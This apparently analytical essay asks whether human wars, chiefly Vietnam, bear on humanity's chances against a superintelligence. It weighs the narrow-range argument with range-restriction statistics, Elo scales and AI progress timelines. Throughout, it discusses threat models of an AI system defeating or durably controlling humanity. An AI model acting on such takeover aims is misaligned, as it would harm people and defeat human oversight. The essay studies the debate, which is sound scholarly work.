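# Do wars between humans tell us anything about fighting a superintelligence?

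## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether humanity could effectively fight a superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has fought such a system, so people on both sides argue from analogies, often to wars between humans. Armies with better weapons, better analysis and more information have often lost to armies with less. Some people infer that greater intelligence would not give an AI decisive power over humanity either. Others think human wars are the wrong comparison. The dispute is partly about history and partly about what it means to call one side in a war "smarter".

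### The United States in Vietnam

Vietnam is the stock example. The United States fought there to keep the government of South Vietnam in power against the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency, and the regular army of North Vietnam. The United States had an enormous advantage in firepower. *Nation building through foreign intervention*, by the economists Dell and Querubin, reports that the tonnage of explosives dropped during the war was twice that of the Second World War, and that the Air Force received over half of the wartime appropriations.

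The Americans also had analysts. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, had applied statistics to bomber operations in the Second World War. According to UnHerd's *How data wrecked American warfare* (2025), he then joined the Ford Motor Company with a group of fellow wartime analysts, the "Whiz Kids", and helped make it a model of efficiency. In Vietnam, his department and its contractors collected large amounts of data. The research institute RAND conducted 2,371 interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, which filled more than 60,000 pages. A project description at the NBER, an American economic research organization, lists wartime datasets on village security, villagers' attitudes, the performance of local militias and naval surveillance.

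South Vietnam still lost the war. By 1970 American officials believed that 93 percent of its rural population lived in "relatively secure" villages, but the last American combat troops left in 1973, and the North Vietnamese army took Saigon in April 1975.

One part of the American data effort later served as a natural experiment, which showed that at least part of the American advantage worked against the American aim. A computer program combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure), which the Air Force used in deciding where to bomb. The planners saw only whole numbers, because the mainframe neither saved nor printed the decimals. A hamlet that scored 2.49 therefore appeared as a 2 and one that scored 2.51 as a 3. The two hardly differed, but the Air Force was a good deal more likely to bomb the first, so the bombing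 is the likely reason for any later differences between such hamlets. In the full study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018, Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced noncommunist civic life. They also compared neighboring military regions that had followed different strategies, and concluded that reliance on overwhelming firepower plausibly led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes toward the United States.

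The Vietnam War is a less clear-cut case than arguments that cite it suggest. The Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam, and the United States never launched a ground invasion of the North. Still, the outcome affected how people think about cleverness in government. The New Republic's *Worst and Dimmest* collected commentators' verdicts on McNamara published after his death, including David Ignatius's line in the *Washington Post* that "Vietnam shattered the rationalist's faith."

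### From Vietnam to superintelligence

The argument about AI runs roughly as follows. The United States was the smarter side in Vietnam by most of the measures its planners cared about, and it lost, so being smarter does not bring victory. A superintelligence would also be the smarter side, by a wider margin, and it might lose for similar reasons.

Writers tend to make only parts of this argument. Feffer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity*, groups Vietnam with the Iraqi insurgents who used roadside bombs and the Taliban who outwaited an occupying army, but the piece is about the Pentagon's use of AI to select targets in Iran and does not discuss superintelligence. Adam Elkus does discuss it in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), using the invasion of Ukraine as the example. Vladimir Putin planned the invasion in near isolation, and informants, spies and senior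 officers each passed upward what the next person wanted to hear. Elkus borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word "friction" for the many ways in which real conditions disrupt a plan, and argues that a machine that needed people to act for it would meet friction too. Elkus also grants that such considerations do not decisively refute AI takeover scenarios.

That concession seems right. One war lost by the advantaged side refutes the claim that a large advantage guarantees victory, but we can't tell from it how often the advantaged side wins. Feffer also mentions Azerbaijan's defeat of Armenia in 2020, in which drones Azerbaijan had bought destroyed the weapons the defenders relied on.

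The main reply to the inference is the narrow-range argument, which is that human adversaries differ too little in intelligence for their wars to show what a far larger gap would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew the best-known illustration of it in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). It is a scale of intelligence on which the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point, with the mouse and the chimpanzee to their left and a long line continuing to the right.

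One reply is that colonial wars did involve very large gaps in power. European empires sent armies with modern rifles, steamships and state bureaucracies against peoples who had far less of all these, yet the weaker side often resisted effectively, sometimes for decades.

The narrow-range argument and the colonial-war reply can both be accepted, because the first is about a gap between minds and the second is about a gap in what those minds had to work with.

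### Three ways of being the smarter side

The phrase "the smarter side" covers at least three different advantages. A *cognitive gap* is a difference in how well two sides can think, learn and plan, not in what they know or own. A *technological and organizational gap* is a difference in weapons, transport, accumulated knowledge, administration and discipline between sides whose members have similar minds. An *information advantage* means knowing more than the opponent about the situation, through sensors, spies or analysis.

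We can tell the first two apart by imagining the equipment taken away. A commenter at the newsletter Understanding AI did this for the European settlement of the Americas, arguing that without modern tools or weapons, the settlers would have needed decades to build guns from scratch. Their advantage over the inhabitants was mostly the accumulated work of earlier generations. A cognitive advantage would survive the loss of the equipment, and the side that had it would rebuild faster.

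People who fear superintelligence blur the distinction between a technological gap and a cognitive one as readily as the sceptics do. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern military. Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), quotes the comparison and objects that "intelligence is not the same as power." The comparison also lacks a cognitive gap, because a cavalryman of 1825 had the same kind of brain as a soldier of today, and the whole difference between them lies in two centuries of industry. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) similarly uses the rout of the Iraqi army in 1991 to illustrate what a lead of a few years in superintelligence might do. That rout came from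 guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. It shows what a technological gap can do on open ground, but a cognitive gap played no visible part in it.

Of the three advantages, the United States clearly had the technological one in Vietnam, with a very large lead in aircraft, artillery, transport and computing. Whether it had the organizational one is less clear. It did not put its military and civilian work in the villages under one program until 1967, while the communists kept replacing their dead through years of losses that American planners had expected to exhaust them.

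The Americans' information advantage, the subject of the McNamara legend, is doubtful too. They had more data, but they may not have known more than their opponents about the things that decided the war. The Army measured progress in enemy dead, and its units inflated the counts and recorded civilians as combatants. Phạm Ngọc Thảo, a colonel who helped run South Vietnam's program of fortified villages in the early 1960s, was a communist agent. A Viet Cong organizer who had grown up in a district could know who there was loyal to whom, which is hard to learn from 169 questions.

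The two sides in the Vietnam War had little or no cognitive gap between them. McNamara was by all accounts brilliant, but so were some of the war's planners in Hanoi, and all of them were human. Vietnam is therefore evidence about a large technological gap combined with an uncertain advantage in information.

That does not make it irrelevant. A sceptic can answer that a superintelligence would have to act through weapons, factories and helpers, so its cognitive advantage would reach the battlefield largely as a technological one, and wars with large technological gaps would be relevant. This is a good point, but better thinking can also change how well a side uses the means it already has. The data behind Dell and Querubin's finding came mostly from the American war effort itself, yet the bombing went on. Perhaps a much better analyst would have seen by 1968 that the bombs were making recruits,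 and the bombing would have changed. Or perhaps the generals would have ignored the analysis, which is what Elkus would predict. We can't tell from Vietnam which would have happened, because no such analyst was there.

The link between intelligence and power may depend on whether we mean individuals or whole societies. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power comes less from scheming than from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Physicists, for example, do not run the world despite their intelligence. Patel finds a stronger link at the level of whole societies. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a Britain with many inventors like him built a global empire. On this view, ability leads to power when many able people cooperate, through the technology and organization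 they create. AI systems might not need a nation to do this, since AIs able to copy themselves could come to outnumber humans as well as outthink them, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

### Superintelligence, victory and control

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable the system must be. Rendall and colleagues define it as a system far more capable than artificial general intelligence, which would itself do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Such a system would be "perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice." Yudkowsky and Soares, as Kraus quotes them, describe a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task and might in time be "smarter than humanity collectively." Outperforming humanity collectively is much harder than outperforming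 each individual, since it means outperforming every laboratory and general staff on Earth combined. For the comparison with wars, the relevant definition is the plainer one, that a superintelligence greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including strategy and invention.

This definition is about performance at thinking. It must leave out armies, factories, money and allies, because including them would assume the answer to the question. Patel encountered this problem in conversation after defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Patel concedes that, by that standard, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence just means getting one's way, a superintelligence wins by definition, and no war could be evidence for or against that. People want to learn from the historical record to what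 extent better thinking leads to getting one's way.

Another worry is that the concept of superintelligence is empty. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot now conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. We can also define superintelligence by its performance, without imagining the thoughts behind it. A chess player who loses every game to a program can tell that the program is better without being able to find its moves.

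"Winning" also needs defining, because it can mean two things. A *decisive conventional victory* means destroying or routing the enemy's regular forces so that they cannot fight on as an army. Aschenbrenner's example, the 100-hour ground war of 1991, is the clearest modern case. The American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. *Durable control* means keeping a population governed, and its resistance suppressed, for years after the battles are over. An army can achieve the first without the second, as the United States later did in Iraq and Afghanistan. In Vietnam it achieved neither, because it never broke the North Vietnamese army, and whatever control it had measured in the villages by 1970 did not last long after it left. When someone cites a war that the stronger side "lost", the war's relevance to AI depends on which of the two that side failed to get, and whether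 an AI would need it.

### Putting a number on a gap

Words like "slightly smarter" and "vastly smarter" are hard to compare across cases. For games there is something better, the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0, is

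$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Equally rated players have *d* = 0 and each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Every additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

The same formula gives a player with a 50-point lead an expected score of only about 0.57. A spectator who had seen only a few dozen games between players that close in rating could easily conclude that chess is mostly luck.

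Generals have no Elo ratings, and the scale does not apply directly to war. It describes contests in which both players start with equal forces, see the whole board and obey the same rules, and none of these conditions held for an insurgent in the Mekong Delta. The scale is still useful because it makes precise how the effect of a skill advantage depends on its size, which means that evidence from one size of gap may be a poor guide to another.

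The available evidence covers gaps of very different sizes and kinds. Tests of human ability and statistics of wars concern only humans. In colonial wars the technological gap was enormous, but the cognitive gap was about the same as in other human wars. Evidence on plainly large cognitive gaps has to come from how humans treat other animals, which looks little like modern war, or from matches against superhuman programs, where the board and the rules are fixed in advance. A result from any of these sources can mislead when applied to the others, so this report takes them one by one.

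## The argument that human wars cover too small a range

### The village idiot and Einstein

When Yudkowsky lectured on AI, he often began by drawing the everyday scale of intelligence, a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. In *My Childhood Role Model* he calls this line parochial, since humans are the only minds we deal with socially. His own line puts the two close together because it measures differences in brain design. All human brains have the same main parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences between Einstein's and the village idiot's, and a chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. Yudkowsky adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the difference between Einstein and the village idiot.

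At a conference in 2006, Douglas Hofstadter, who writes on minds and machines, objected to the drawing and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to culture. He had read about planet-sized minds in science fiction at twelve, so he did not see Einstein as the far end of the scale. He admits that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar line in a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, with the physicist Ed Witten in Einstein's place. On his line, AI starts at zero and takes many years of hard work to reach the mouse, many more to reach the chimpanzee and more again to reach the village idiot, but it passes Witten a few moments later. Bostrom then turned to power, noting that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, but that what happens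 to chimpanzees now depends more on us than on them.

People have mostly used the line to argue about how fast AI will develop. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives the extreme case, in which AI reaches the level of an average person on January 1st, 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. Katja Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) set out the reasoning behind such forecasts. The argument is that the brains of the least and most intelligent humans are almost identical, and a series of imperceptible changes could turn one into the other, so the range of human intelligence must be narrow and AI should cross it very quickly. Grace called this "superficially plausible".

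The narrow-range argument applies the same picture to war. Every general, minister and weapons designer in history sits on the short stretch between the village idiot and Einstein. Human armies can differ in almost everything else, but none has ever been much smarter than its opponent. If intelligence seems to have mattered little in their wars, that may be because the two sides hardly differed in it.

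People on internet forums sometimes make this argument by comparing a human with a dog. When a sceptic objects that a high IQ does not bring might and power, someone replies that the sceptic is thinking of tiny differences in intelligence and should imagine two armies, one led by a human and the other by a dog. According to this reply, the human would win every time, and would also win any other contest if both had time to plan and could use whatever others of their species had made.

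This is right about dogs, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A dog can't read a map or give an order, so an army led by a dog has no commander. The example shows that commanding an army takes a minimum of intelligence that every human general has, but it doesn't show whether there is another such threshold above the best human generals. It also mixes a technological gap with the cognitive one, because the things other humans have made include rifles and radios.

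### How a narrow sample hides a cause

The narrow-range argument relies on an effect statisticians call range restriction, in which a cause looks weak when the sample contains little variation in it. Armed forces face this problem whenever they check how well their entrance tests predict job performance, because they can observe performance only among the recruits they accepted, most of whom scored well.

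Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, illustrate the size of the effect with 5,000 simulated people whose test scores and performance have a correlation of 0.60. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation between two things, and 1 means a perfect one.) When they keep only the top-scoring half, the correlation falls to 0.398. Each extra point still predicts the same gain in performance, but the correlation falls because the remaining people differ less in their scores and just as much in everything else that affects their work.

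The standard correction goes back to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1903. Let *r* be the correlation in the narrow sample, and let *u* be the spread of the cause in the wide population divided by its spread in the narrow sample, with both spreads measured as standard deviations. The correlation in the wide population is then

$$r_{\text{wide}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

We can derive this formula by assuming that the outcome is a straight-line effect of the cause plus noise. The square of the correlation, *r*², is then the share of the variation in the outcome associated with the cause, and 1 − *r*² is the share due to noise. If the cause varies *u* times as widely while the noise stays the same, the ratio *r*²/(1 − *r*²) grows by a factor of *u*², and solving for the new correlation gives the formula. In Dunbar and Linn's simulation, the formula corrects the correlation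 from 0.398 to 0.577, close to the true value.

Nobody has measured the correlation between the intelligence of armies and their success, so any numbers for war are invented. Suppose the correlation among human adversaries is 0.10. Intelligence then accounts for 1 percent of the variation in outcomes, and a historian who concludes that it hardly matters is describing the sample correctly. Now suppose that the gaps in some wider collection of wars, including wars with AIs, are spread out ten times as much, so that *u* = 10. The formula gives

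$$r_{\text{wide}} = \frac{0.10 \times 10}{\sqrt{1 - 0.01 + 1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.99}} \approx 0.71$$

and intelligence now accounts for about half of the variation. Something that barely matters in one sample can be the main cause in another, though it works in exactly the same way in both. This is the strongest thing the narrow-range argument has going for it, and it means that a weak link between intelligence and victory in human wars doesn't establish a weak link in general.

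The figure of 0.71 describes an imaginary collection of wars with intelligence gaps of many sizes, but the worry about AI concerns one war with a very large gap. Under the same assumptions, with a correlation of 0.10, each standard deviation of advantage in intelligence improves the expected result by a tenth of a standard deviation, so an advantage of ten standard deviations improves it by one. If equal sides have even chances and the noise follows a bell curve, the much smarter side wins about 84 percent of the time, which leaves the other side about one chance in six.

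The correction also magnifies errors in the original figure. Dunbar and Linn calculate that when the wide spread is three times the narrow one and the sample has 100 cases, correcting a correlation to 0.5 raises its standard error from 0.096 to 0.198. A correlation of 0.10 in a sample of 100 wars has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.30. If the wide spread is ten times the narrow one, the correction stretches that interval to roughly −0.70 to 0.95, so such a sample could not show whether greater intelligence would help or hurt.

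### What the correction takes for granted

Pearson's formula assumes that the relation between cause and outcome is a straight line over the whole wide range, including the part nobody has observed. It also assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere along that line.

Military psychologists can sometimes check these assumptions against data covering the full range, but no such data exist for superintelligence. Dunbar and Linn describe a 1985 study by Booth-Kewley that used complete classes from seven Navy training schools. Booth-Kewley cut each class down to its higher scorers, applied the correction, and compared the result with the correlation in the full class. The corrected figures were generally closer to the full-class correlation than the uncorrected ones, but they were often too high.

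The studies that Dunbar and Linn review also found that the formula corrects too little if the line is flatter at the extremes of the test scale than in the middle, and can correct too much if it is steeper there. Recruits come from the top of the scale, so researchers have observed an extreme. In human wars the two sides are close together and nobody has observed a large gap, so the errors are reversed. The figure of 0.71 is too high if the benefit of intelligence tails off at large gaps, and too low if it grows there.

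The effect of chance might also change. A much better planner could prepare for more of the things that go wrong, so chance would affect the result less. But the planner could also attempt stranger and more complicated plans that go wrong in ways nobody has seen before.

So the formula can't settle the dispute between people who fear a superintelligence and people who doubt its power. They disagree mainly about what happens to the line outside the human range, and applying the formula there means assuming that the line continues straight.

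### Three curves through the same wars

A side's expected result could depend on its advantage in intelligence in at least three ways. Here *g* is the advantage, in standard deviations of the gap between human adversaries, and the result is also in standard deviations.

On the steady curve the expected result is 0.1*g*, as in the example above. The levelling-off curve is 0.3 tanh(*g*/3), which starts with the same slope as the steady one but never rises above 0.3. The threshold curve is 0.1*g* up to an advantage of 4, and beyond that each further standard deviation adds a full 1 instead of 0.1. With the same noise as before, the smarter side comes out ahead this often:

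| Advantage of the smarter side | Steady | Levelling off | Sharply rising past a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 2 standard deviations | 58% | 57% | 58% |
| 10 standard deviations | 84% | 62% | over 99% |

If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of human wars fall within two standard deviations, where the three curves are practically the same. A historian would need thousands of wars with a gap of exactly two standard deviations to tell a 57 percent chance of winning from a 58 percent chance. At ten standard deviations, one curve implies a modest edge, another a strong advantage, and the third near certainty of winning.

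Political scientists have the same problem with ordinary forecasts. In *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, King and Zeng (2007) fit a straight line and a parabola to simulated data that lie between 1 and 2 on the horizontal axis. The two fit about equally well there, but their predictions diverge widely between 2 and 6. Over much of that range, the confidence interval around one model's prediction does not contain the other's, because each interval is calculated on the assumption that its model is correct. In their simplest example, if one more year of education adds $1,000 to a person's income, a straight-line model implies that 50 more years would add $50,000.

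They also prove, assuming only that the true relation is continuous, that the further a question lies from the data, the more its answer can depend on the choice of model. Looking for a better model doesn't help, because the data give no reason to choose one model over another. Only better data, better theory or a different question would help.

Each curve has some theoretical support. The case for levelling off is that some tasks have little headroom, meaning that performance can't rise far above the best human level. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives several examples. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, a fork can't get much better than the forks we have, and it may be impossible to forecast a chaotic system such as the weather beyond a certain point. If war is mostly like the weather, a superintelligent general would soon face the same uncertainty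 as a human one.

Grace expects more headroom where people are slow because thinking is slow, or where they use inefficient methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators. She also expects it in contests, where being better than the opponent helps even if both are already very good. War is a contest, and much staff work is slow thinking. But moving an army and building a factory take time however fast the planning goes. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she does not find this obvious.

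The case for a threshold comes mostly from human evolution. Bostrom argues in his talk that the changes separating a human brain from an ape's cannot be very complicated, because there have been only about 250,000 generations since our common ancestor. These minor changes took us "from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental ballistic missiles." If they had that large an effect, further changes could have a comparable one.

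Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, disputed this in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, Davis argued that brains had grown a great deal before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. Bostrom expected a supercomputer to be to us as a man is to a mouse. Davis asked what would happen if it were more like an elephant to a mouse. Elephants have vastly larger brains than mice but have not taken over the world of mice. Davis's example looks like the levelling-off curve, while Bostrom's looks like the threshold. Neither example comes from war, so the objection that human wars cover too small a range doesn't apply to either.

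### If human wars are uninformative, they are uninformative for everyone

If the narrow-range argument is entirely correct, human wars give no evidence about what a very large cognitive gap would do. That applies to Vietnam, which sceptics cite, and to wars cited on the other side, such as the 1991 rout of the Iraqi army, which Aschenbrenner used to illustrate a lead in superintelligence.

In the table, the threshold curve and the levelling-off curve predict almost the same results at human-sized gaps. A record of human wars in which intelligence made little visible difference is therefore about equally likely under both. To update on evidence, we multiply the odds of one hypothesis against another by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first divided by its probability under the second. Here the ratio is close to 1, so reading military history should barely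 change the probability someone gives the threshold curve, whether they started at 10 percent or 90 percent.

The narrow-range argument therefore removes a reason for doubting that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but it gives no reason for thinking that one could. These are easy to confuse, because "human wars can't show that intelligence doesn't win" sounds like "intelligence wins". The dog example adds to the confusion because it vividly illustrates a very large gap ending in total victory. That picture may be accurate, but the case for it has to rest on something other than the narrowness of the human range.

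Human wars are still informative in some ways. They would be a fair guide to the chances of an AI only slightly better than the best human staff, because it would be within the human range or near its edge, where the three curves still agree. We can also learn things from wars that don't depend on the gap in intelligence between the two sides, such as how much food and fuel an army needs, how often equipment breaks down, and how long a population under bombardment keeps working. A superintelligence would face these constraints at first, though it might find ways around some of them.

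### Whether the distances mean anything

Another objection is that the picture depends on the units used to measure intelligence. Suppose one person says that Einstein was only slightly smarter than the village idiot, but that success in physics is extremely sensitive to intelligence. Another says that Einstein was vastly smarter, and that success in physics rises in proportion to intelligence. Both expect the same discoveries from the same people and differ only in how they number the scale, just as one engineer might measure a sound by its power and another in decibels.

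The objection also matters for the statistics, because "ten times the spread" means nothing until somebody chooses a scale. Humans are close together in brain anatomy, so Yudkowsky's drawing looks right on that scale. If the scale is discoveries in physics, nearly everyone scores zero and Einstein is far to the right, where Hofstadter wanted to put him.

Contests allow a less arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose Ann scores ten points for every one that Bob scores against her, and Bob does the same against Carl. If the ratios multiply, as the Elo system assumes, Ann should score a hundred points for every one that Carl scores against her. The logarithms of these ratios can serve as distances along a line. To base ten they are 1, 1 and 2, so the gap from Ann to Carl is the sum of the two smaller gaps. The ratios themselves can't be used this way, because 10 and 10 do not add up to 100.

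This is the log-odds scale, and Elo ratings are the same scale multiplied by 400. If *E* is a player's expected score per game, turning the Elo formula around gives the rating difference:

$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}$$

It also matches how people talk about improvement. A player who gains 50 points from solving puzzles and another 50 from studying openings has improved twice as much as someone who did only the puzzles. This is hard to see from the ratios of expected scores, which are about 1.33 for 50 points and 1.78 for 100. An 800-point gap is twice as big as a 400-point gap, but the ratios can make it look ten times as big.

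Log-odds settle the question of units for chess, and they would for any contest that the same players repeat many times. They help less with war, because nobody knows how to convert a gap in chess skill into an advantage in a military campaign. The assumption that the ratios multiply can also fail, for example when one style of play happens to be good against another, or when two players are so far apart in skill that they never play each other.

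A deeper problem is that a log-odds scale for war would measure results, so a larger gap on it would mean better odds of winning by definition. All three curves would become the same straight line, and people would instead disagree about how many units ahead a superintelligence would be. To ask how much intelligence matters in war, we have to measure intelligence by something other than winning wars, which leaves the choice of units open again.

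Placing intelligence on a single line also means reducing many abilities to one number. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) discusses the linear scale used by Ray Kurzweil, another writer on superintelligence. Such a scale places AI built for one function below humans, even if it performs that function better, because humans can do many other things. An army needs codebreaking, logistics, engineering and a sense of whom to trust. A system could be far ahead of humans in some of these and behind in others, so its distance from humans on the line would not predict how it would do in a war.

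### Katja Grace's reply

Grace anticipated the narrow-range argument in her 2022 essay. She was answering the claim that superhuman AI would overpower humanity because it was smarter. She began with evidence that cognitive ability is not a large factor in success. People with high IQs earn more, but they don't run the world. Elected representatives are smarter than average, but not by much, and "MENSA isn't a major force in the world," she wrote.

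Grace then considered an objection to her own evidence. Humans may be so alike in capability that intelligence could matter much more than other traits without this showing up in comparisons of "near-identical humans". She wrote that this "does not seem to be true", because the difference between mediocre and top human performance is often large compared with the whole range below mediocre, as in chess. If she is right, people in everyday life vary enough in ability for the weak link between ability and power to count as real evidence.

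Her answer shifts the discussion from brains to performance. That seems right to me for this question, since wars depend on what people can do rather than on how similar their brains are anatomically. Her answer still leaves two problems, though.

Grace compares the human range with what lies below it, but the narrow-range argument is about what lies above it. A champion can be much further above a mediocre player than the mediocre player is above a beginner, and a superintelligence could still be much further above the champion.

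The other problem is that her evidence is about individuals, while wars are between large groups. Groups can be very similar even when their members differ enormously. If a side's intelligence were the average of 100 people picked at random from the same population, the spread between sides would be only a tenth of the spread between individuals, which is the ratio in the worked example above. Real armies don't simply average their members. A brilliant or incompetent commander can matter more than thousands of privates, and both sides try, sometimes successfully, to promote their ablest officers. But two large countries will usually each have some very able people to promote, so a wide range of ability among humans does not by itself mean a wide gap between the two sides of a war.

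## How much human ability varies

Grace's reply to the narrow-range argument depends on the factual claim that people's abilities differ greatly. The evidence looks contradictory at first, because the best people are thousands of times better than the worst on some measures and two or three times better on others.

### The case that the range is wide

*The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collects evidence that human ability varies widely. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion. The Elo formula implies that, with a rating gap of 2,000, the champion would score 100,000 times as many game points as the beginner, though nobody has played enough such games to check. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least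 productive ones, who were also the most numerous. Some people claim that programmers also differ by a factor of ten, but others dispute this. In one year's Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

Scientists and Putnam entrants are already unusually able, so the general population should vary even more. But AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of the variation comes from general cognitive ability and how much from learning or skills that have little to do with thinking. This problem is especially serious for the chess figures, because a world champion has studied the game since childhood and a beginner has not. Much of the 2,000-point gap is therefore a difference in what the two players know.

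AI Impacts says that the range of human ability is wide relative to the range below it, but this is hard to establish even for chess. Relying on guesses from an internet forum, Grace puts amateur play between 400 and 2,800 points above random moves. If the gap is 400 points, the human range is five times as wide as the gap, but if it is 2,800 points, the human range is narrower.

### Wechsler's small ratios

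The psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed widely used intelligence tests, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*. According to William Stephenson's review of the book, Wechsler went through some ninety major studies, the largest covering nearly 100,000 people. For each capacity, he divided the measurement of the 999th person in every 1,000 by that of the 2nd. He left out the first and last to keep outliers from determining the result.

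| Capacity | Ratio of the extremes |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

The ratios tend to be higher for more complex capacities, but most are between about 1.2 and a little over 3. Wechsler inferred that people differ less than they usually think, and that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person.

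Stephenson admired the book but thought the result depended on the units. University College London gave an intelligence test to some 400 applicants a year, and the scores near the two extremes were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. The test had a time limit. Stephenson argued that a longer test with more questions would widen the gap, and that testing a wide enough range of people could push the ratio into the hundreds.

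### Why both can be right

Stephenson's objection applies to chess too. Dividing a rating of 2800 by one of 800 gives 3.5, which would fit in Wechsler's table, yet the Elo formula predicts that the stronger player would outscore the weaker by 100,000 to 1. The ratio of the ratings is meaningless because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. Modern IQ scores also have an arbitrary zero. The test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and if they had set the average at 1,000 instead, Wechsler's ratio would be about 1.1. His ratios are sounder for pulse rates and high jumps, which are measured from a true zero.

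The two sides also compare different people. Wechsler excluded the top person in every 1,000, while a world chess champion is one in many millions.

Even when the same people are measured in good units, small differences in capacity can produce large differences in results. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and any mistake ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes the proof in 67 percent of attempts. Someone who gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes it in about 1 percent. The first person is only 1.2 times as reliable at each step but nearly 60 times as likely to finish. Wechsler similarly believed that a genius's slight edge in capacity led to a vast difference in output.

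So the premise of the narrow-range argument is roughly true of many basic capacities but false of many results. Wars depend on results, which supports Grace's argument. But the same arithmetic applies above the human range. On a plan of 500 steps, a planner who is right 98 percent of the time at each step succeeds about once in 24,000 attempts, while one who is right 99.9 percent of the time succeeds in 61 percent of them. Real planners notice and repair mistakes, so the true difference would be much smaller. AI Impacts explicitly leaves aside how far intelligence could go beyond the best humans.

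### How long machines took to cross the range

Another way to judge how widely human ability varies is to measure how long AI took to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. In chess it took about 49 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The first complete chess program, in 1957, seems to have played at a rating of about 800, though the sources for early ratings are poor. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating. AI Impacts therefore counts from 1957 to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was at 2851.

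Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that they had passed beginners by 1987 and dates superhuman play to 2017. In May of that year, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and by October a newer version had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. Other timelines from AI Impacts (2020) give over 30 years for draughts and about 20 for StarCraft, a real-time strategy computer game, where the endpoint was only a high professional level. Image classifiers took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

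AI has progressed much faster in mathematics. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems achieved a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for high-school students, by solving four of the six problems. A year later, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the later results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution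 of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

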